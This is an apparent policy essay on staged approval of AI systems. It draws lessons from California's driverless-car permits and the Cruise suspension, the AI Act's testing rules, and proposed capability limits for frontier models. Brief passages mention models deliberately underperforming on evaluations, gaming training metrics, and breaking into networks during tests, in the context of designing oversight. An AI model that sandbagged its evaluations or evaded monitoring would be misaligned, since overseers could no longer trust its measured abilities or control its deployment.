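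The rule for widening a permit is more precise. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that require an amended permit, such as new areas, new types of road, different hours and a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher. For most light vehicles, each amendment requires at least another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. New driving software is not on the list unless it adds undisclosed functions. If an AI regulator copied the list, a provider could replace GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra halfway through a trial without amending its approval.

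Instead of fully suspending a company, the department can reduce its fleet, area or hours, or require a human driver again. It can impose these restrictions immediately if there is an "imminent hazard", which California DMV's testing rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before anyone can finish investigating the risk.

### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had reached the commercial stage by 2023. It could offer free driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, but charge for them only at night and in limited areas. On 10 August the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, removed those restrictions for Cruise and gave its competitor Waymo similar permission.

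The commission had limited evidence. "We do not yet have the data to judge AVs" against human drivers, commissioner John Reynolds said in the CPUC's announcement (2023), although he believed the technology could make roads safer. CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* relied on Cruise having met the programme's requirements and submitted a complete passenger safety plan, which shows what a company intends to do rather than how its cars behave.

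San Francisco had asked the commission to require cars to meet safety standards first and then expand their use incrementally, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) reports that the commissioners approved the change three to one and that the city filed motions to put it on hold.

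On 2 October another vehicle hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to seven miles per hour. The order says that the video Cruise showed officials the next day ended at the first stop, and that Cruise did not mention the later movement. The department heard about it from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise said at the time that it had shown officials the whole recording.

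The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing on 24 October 2023. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives both the cars' performance and misrepresentation of safety information as grounds. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it fell back to an earlier stage. The order stopped driverless testing until the DMV could determine whether the cars were safe, and it did not depend on proof that all of them were dangerous.

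It is unclear whether a slower expansion would have prevented the crash, since Cruise could already run free driverless rides across the city. But the case shows that regulators need information to withdraw approval quickly. Driverless cars stayed on the road for 22 days after the crash, partly because the regulator lacked the footage it needed. In an AI trial, reports of serious incidents and the original logs should therefore go to the regulator automatically. California requires commercial cars to record at least the 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, but in this case the decisive movement came after the collision.

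### When a trial is better than a ban

The earlier one-step calculation can be extended to a trial. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, that each acceptable system brings a benefit of 4 and that each dangerous one does harm of 100. Nobody audits them. Instead, every system goes through a trial at 5% of full scale, which reveals 60% of the dangerous systems and wrongly stops none of the acceptable ones. If harm grows in proportion to use, the totals are:

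| | During the trial | After the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from 950 acceptable systems | 190 | 3,610 |
| Harm from dangerous systems | 250, from all 50 | 1,900, from the 20 that the trial missed |
| Net value | −60 | 1,710 |

The total is 1,650, or 1.65 per system, compared with 0 for a ban and −1.2 for deploying everything at once. The trial loses value but prevents a far larger loss later.

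But if dangerous systems do their full harm at first use, they cause harm of 5,000 during the trial before anyone can react. The value is then −1.2 per system, the same as for unrestricted release. Finding 30 of the dangerous systems doesn't help because their harm has already happened.

Even when harm is gradual, high stakes can rule out a trial. At a harm of 100, this trial beats a ban if it reveals at least 26% of the dangerous systems, but at 1,000 it must reveal 98%. At 10,000, the trial alone does more harm than the benefits of all the acceptable systems can offset, so it could beat a ban only if it ran at less than 0.8% of full scale. A trial that small may not have enough users to reveal much.

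A weak audit and a trial can work well together. With a harm of 100, an audit that catches half of the dangerous systems and wrongly fails 10% of the acceptable ones yields 0.92 per system. Adding the trial raises this to about 2.35, provided the trial still reveals 60% of the dangerous systems that the audit missed. The 60% figure may be optimistic if the audit and the trial test for the same faults.

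Staged approval therefore suits harm that is visible, gradual and reversible. Discrimination by a hiring ranker grows as more employers use the ranker, and the provider can detect it by measuring the right thing. But a system that helps someone make a biological weapon could do its full harm after a single use.

### Real-world testing under the AI Act

The AI Act lets a provider test a system in a regulatory sandbox, for a limited time and under an authority's supervision, before selling it. The provider and the authority agree on a plan, which can include tests in real-world conditions. Under the amended Article 57, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, each member state must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned. The AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises.

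Article 60 allows real-world tests outside a sandbox. It originally covered only the uses listed in Annex III, but the amendments added products such as medical devices. A test can last six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. Participants must generally give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

A CV ranker could meet the last condition by running in the background while recruiters choose candidates without seeing its scores. The provider would then compare their shortlist with the ranker's. Nobody would miss out on a job because of the ranker, but the trial would not show whether recruiters would trust its scores too much.

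The new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests of AI in vehicles, aircraft and other products regulated under separate laws. These tests need an agreed plan and most of the safeguards in Article 60, but not the requirement that decisions be reversible. That omission makes sense because a car's decision to turn into a cyclist can't be reversed, but it means the physical test conditions have to protect people.

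Article 60's approval rule is weak where examiners are scarce. Where national law provides for approval by silence, a test counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days. An overworked authority could therefore let a test begin before anyone has read the plan.

The Act also has no rule for when a test can be expanded, so a successful test does not entitle the provider to a larger one. Most providers can skip testing with an authority and go straight to self-assessment. A provider can use a sandbox report as evidence in a later conformity assessment, but the report does not replace the assessment.

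Sandboxes may still help authorities decide what counts as acceptable. *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box* (Goodman, 2023) argues that standards bodies are unlikely to settle questions such as when a dataset is "sufficiently representative", because the answer involves competing interests. It suggests that authorities and providers work out conventions through sandboxes. This could gradually produce the pass marks that auditors lack. But the first conventions would come from a few volunteers, so authorities should publish their reasoning and let people affected by the systems object.

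### Restricted release of frontier models

Some developers have staged model releases without a law requiring it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and maintainers of important software, so that they could find and fix security flaws. Because customers did not receive the weights, Anthropic could cut off anyone who misused the model.

Giving defenders early access is sensible when a model can help both attackers and defenders. But Anthropic chose the users and decided when to widen access, so the scheme had no outside examiner. Established software companies are also unlikely to try to hack into hospitals, so their experience could show that the model finds flaws, but not how well its safeguards would stop a criminal.

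A head start for defenders may not last long either, because one company's restraint helps them only until a competitor releases a similar model. Within months, OpenAI had a model, GPT-6 Astra, that could break into much better protected networks.

### Successive limits on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that models become more capable only in stages. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI wrote with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on the limits, and safeguards would have to be in place before each increase in capability.

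*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a way to measure such limits. His measure is a model's perplexity after its first stage of training. Perplexity shows how well the model predicts text, and a lower value is better. If the model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the actual next pieces of text, its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. For example, a model that gives every correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

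Unlike a limit on computing power, perplexity reflects improvements in training methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of the measures to track, and credits OpenAI with publishing its figures despite a real disadvantage to itself. A developer can also calculate perplexity without asking the model to perform a task, so the model has less chance to underperform on purpose.

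Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Kaplan also considers loss easy to game, and expects a limit on it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A developer could stay below the limit and still train its model intensively to break into networks.

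This objection seems right for a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements. Results from practice networks could reveal some abilities that perplexity misses.

Deciding when a company may go past a limit is a harder problem. In Kaplan's summary of the proposal, companies would wait until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Auditors' methods are weakest at judging whether it has. A company could use better measures of capability to decide when to stop, but not to decide when it is safe to continue.

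Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking other figures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This would help them check whether the company had reached a milestone. As with OpenAI's proposal, though, participation would be voluntary.

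### Where staged approval fails

Staged release does not prevent harm that occurs before release. The break-ins that Anthropic and AISI reported happened during tests, and a thief could steal a model's weights before the model has any customers. Developers therefore need stages inside the company too, such as running a model in a sealed environment before giving it any internet access. A regulator that first sees a model when its developer wants to sell it could not prevent these earlier harms.

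Once a developer publishes the weights, the rule for withdrawal no longer works. A regulator could require the developer to complete every other stage first, but hosted use may not show what happens when people remove the safeguards from their own copies. Testers would have to remove the safeguards themselves and test the system before publication.

Trial users may also differ from later ones. Goodman recalls that researchers who built tools to detect COVID-19 in adults used data from children without the disease, and some tools learned to recognise children instead. Such a tool would have performed very well in a trial with sick adults and healthy children. For the CV ranker, the five employers should come from different industries, and some should receive many applications from people with career gaps.

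Pressure to widen use grows as a trial continues, because the company has spent money, its first customers may rely on the product, and a regulator that has seen no accidents has little reason to refuse. Setting the conditions for wider use in advance helps, because the regulator can then refuse if they are not met, without having to prove that the product is dangerous.

Frontier models may change too quickly for long trials. A six-month trial is reasonable for hiring software, but the developer of a frontier model could have a successor ready before the trial ends. Few models would reach general sale if every successor had to start from the first stage, but if successors inherited permission, one could be sold with a new ability that nobody had assessed. A compromise would be to repeat the tests of dangerous abilities for every new model, and return the model to an earlier stage only if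 the results had changed substantially.

### Three other rules between a ban and free sale

A regulator could permit only the uses that examiners can assess. A hospital might use a general-purpose model to read one kind of scan, for which doctors can confirm the answers, but not to recommend treatments. This keeps some of the benefit that a ban would lose. Limited approval works best when the product is incapable of unapproved uses. California, for example, requires driverless cars to be incapable of driving themselves outside their approved conditions. A hospital product can likewise be locked to one task, but a chatbot that answers almost any question relies on filters and terms of service to prevent unapproved uses. Users can get round the filters, and the terms will not deter a criminal.

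Another option is to require designs that people can inspect. A CV ranker could add up points for qualifications and experience, using a list that the auditor can read in full. A deduction for career gaps would then be obvious, although the auditor would still have to notice when an innocent-looking item, such as recent continuous employment, has the same effect. This is a reasonable requirement for hiring, where a simple scoring system may perform nearly as well as a complicated one. For frontier models it would amount to a ban, since nobody knows how to build an equally capable model that people can inspect like this. In *AuditBench*, even tools that examined models' internals often failed to help.

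The last option is to hold companies liable and make them buy insurance. Insurers would have their own money at risk, so they might examine products more carefully than an auditor paid by the developer. But they would need the same knowledge as auditors. In the earlier example, one system in 20 does harm of 100, so an insurer that cannot tell dangerous systems from acceptable ones must charge at least 5 per system to cover it all. No provider would pay that for a product that earns 4. Full insurance would then have the same effect as a ban until someone learned to tell the systems apart.

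If the law requires providers to insure against a harm of only 10, the premium falls to 0.5 and they can sell everything, but victims bear most of the loss. California requires companies that test driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. That may cover a serious road accident, but it is only 0.5% of the $1 billion in damage that Illinois treats as catastrophic. American nuclear law partly solves this problem by combining private insurance of about $500 million per site with a shared pool, for a total of about $16 billion. Frontier developers could form a similar pool, which would also give each developer a reason to monitor the others.

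California also lets companies insure themselves, so no insurer examines the product. An AI law should not allow self-insurance if it relies on insurers to make up for weak auditors. Insurance also depends on victims being able to show who harmed them. A pedestrian can identify the car that hit her, but an applicant may never learn that a ranking system rejected him, and a hospital may not find out which model helped its attacker.
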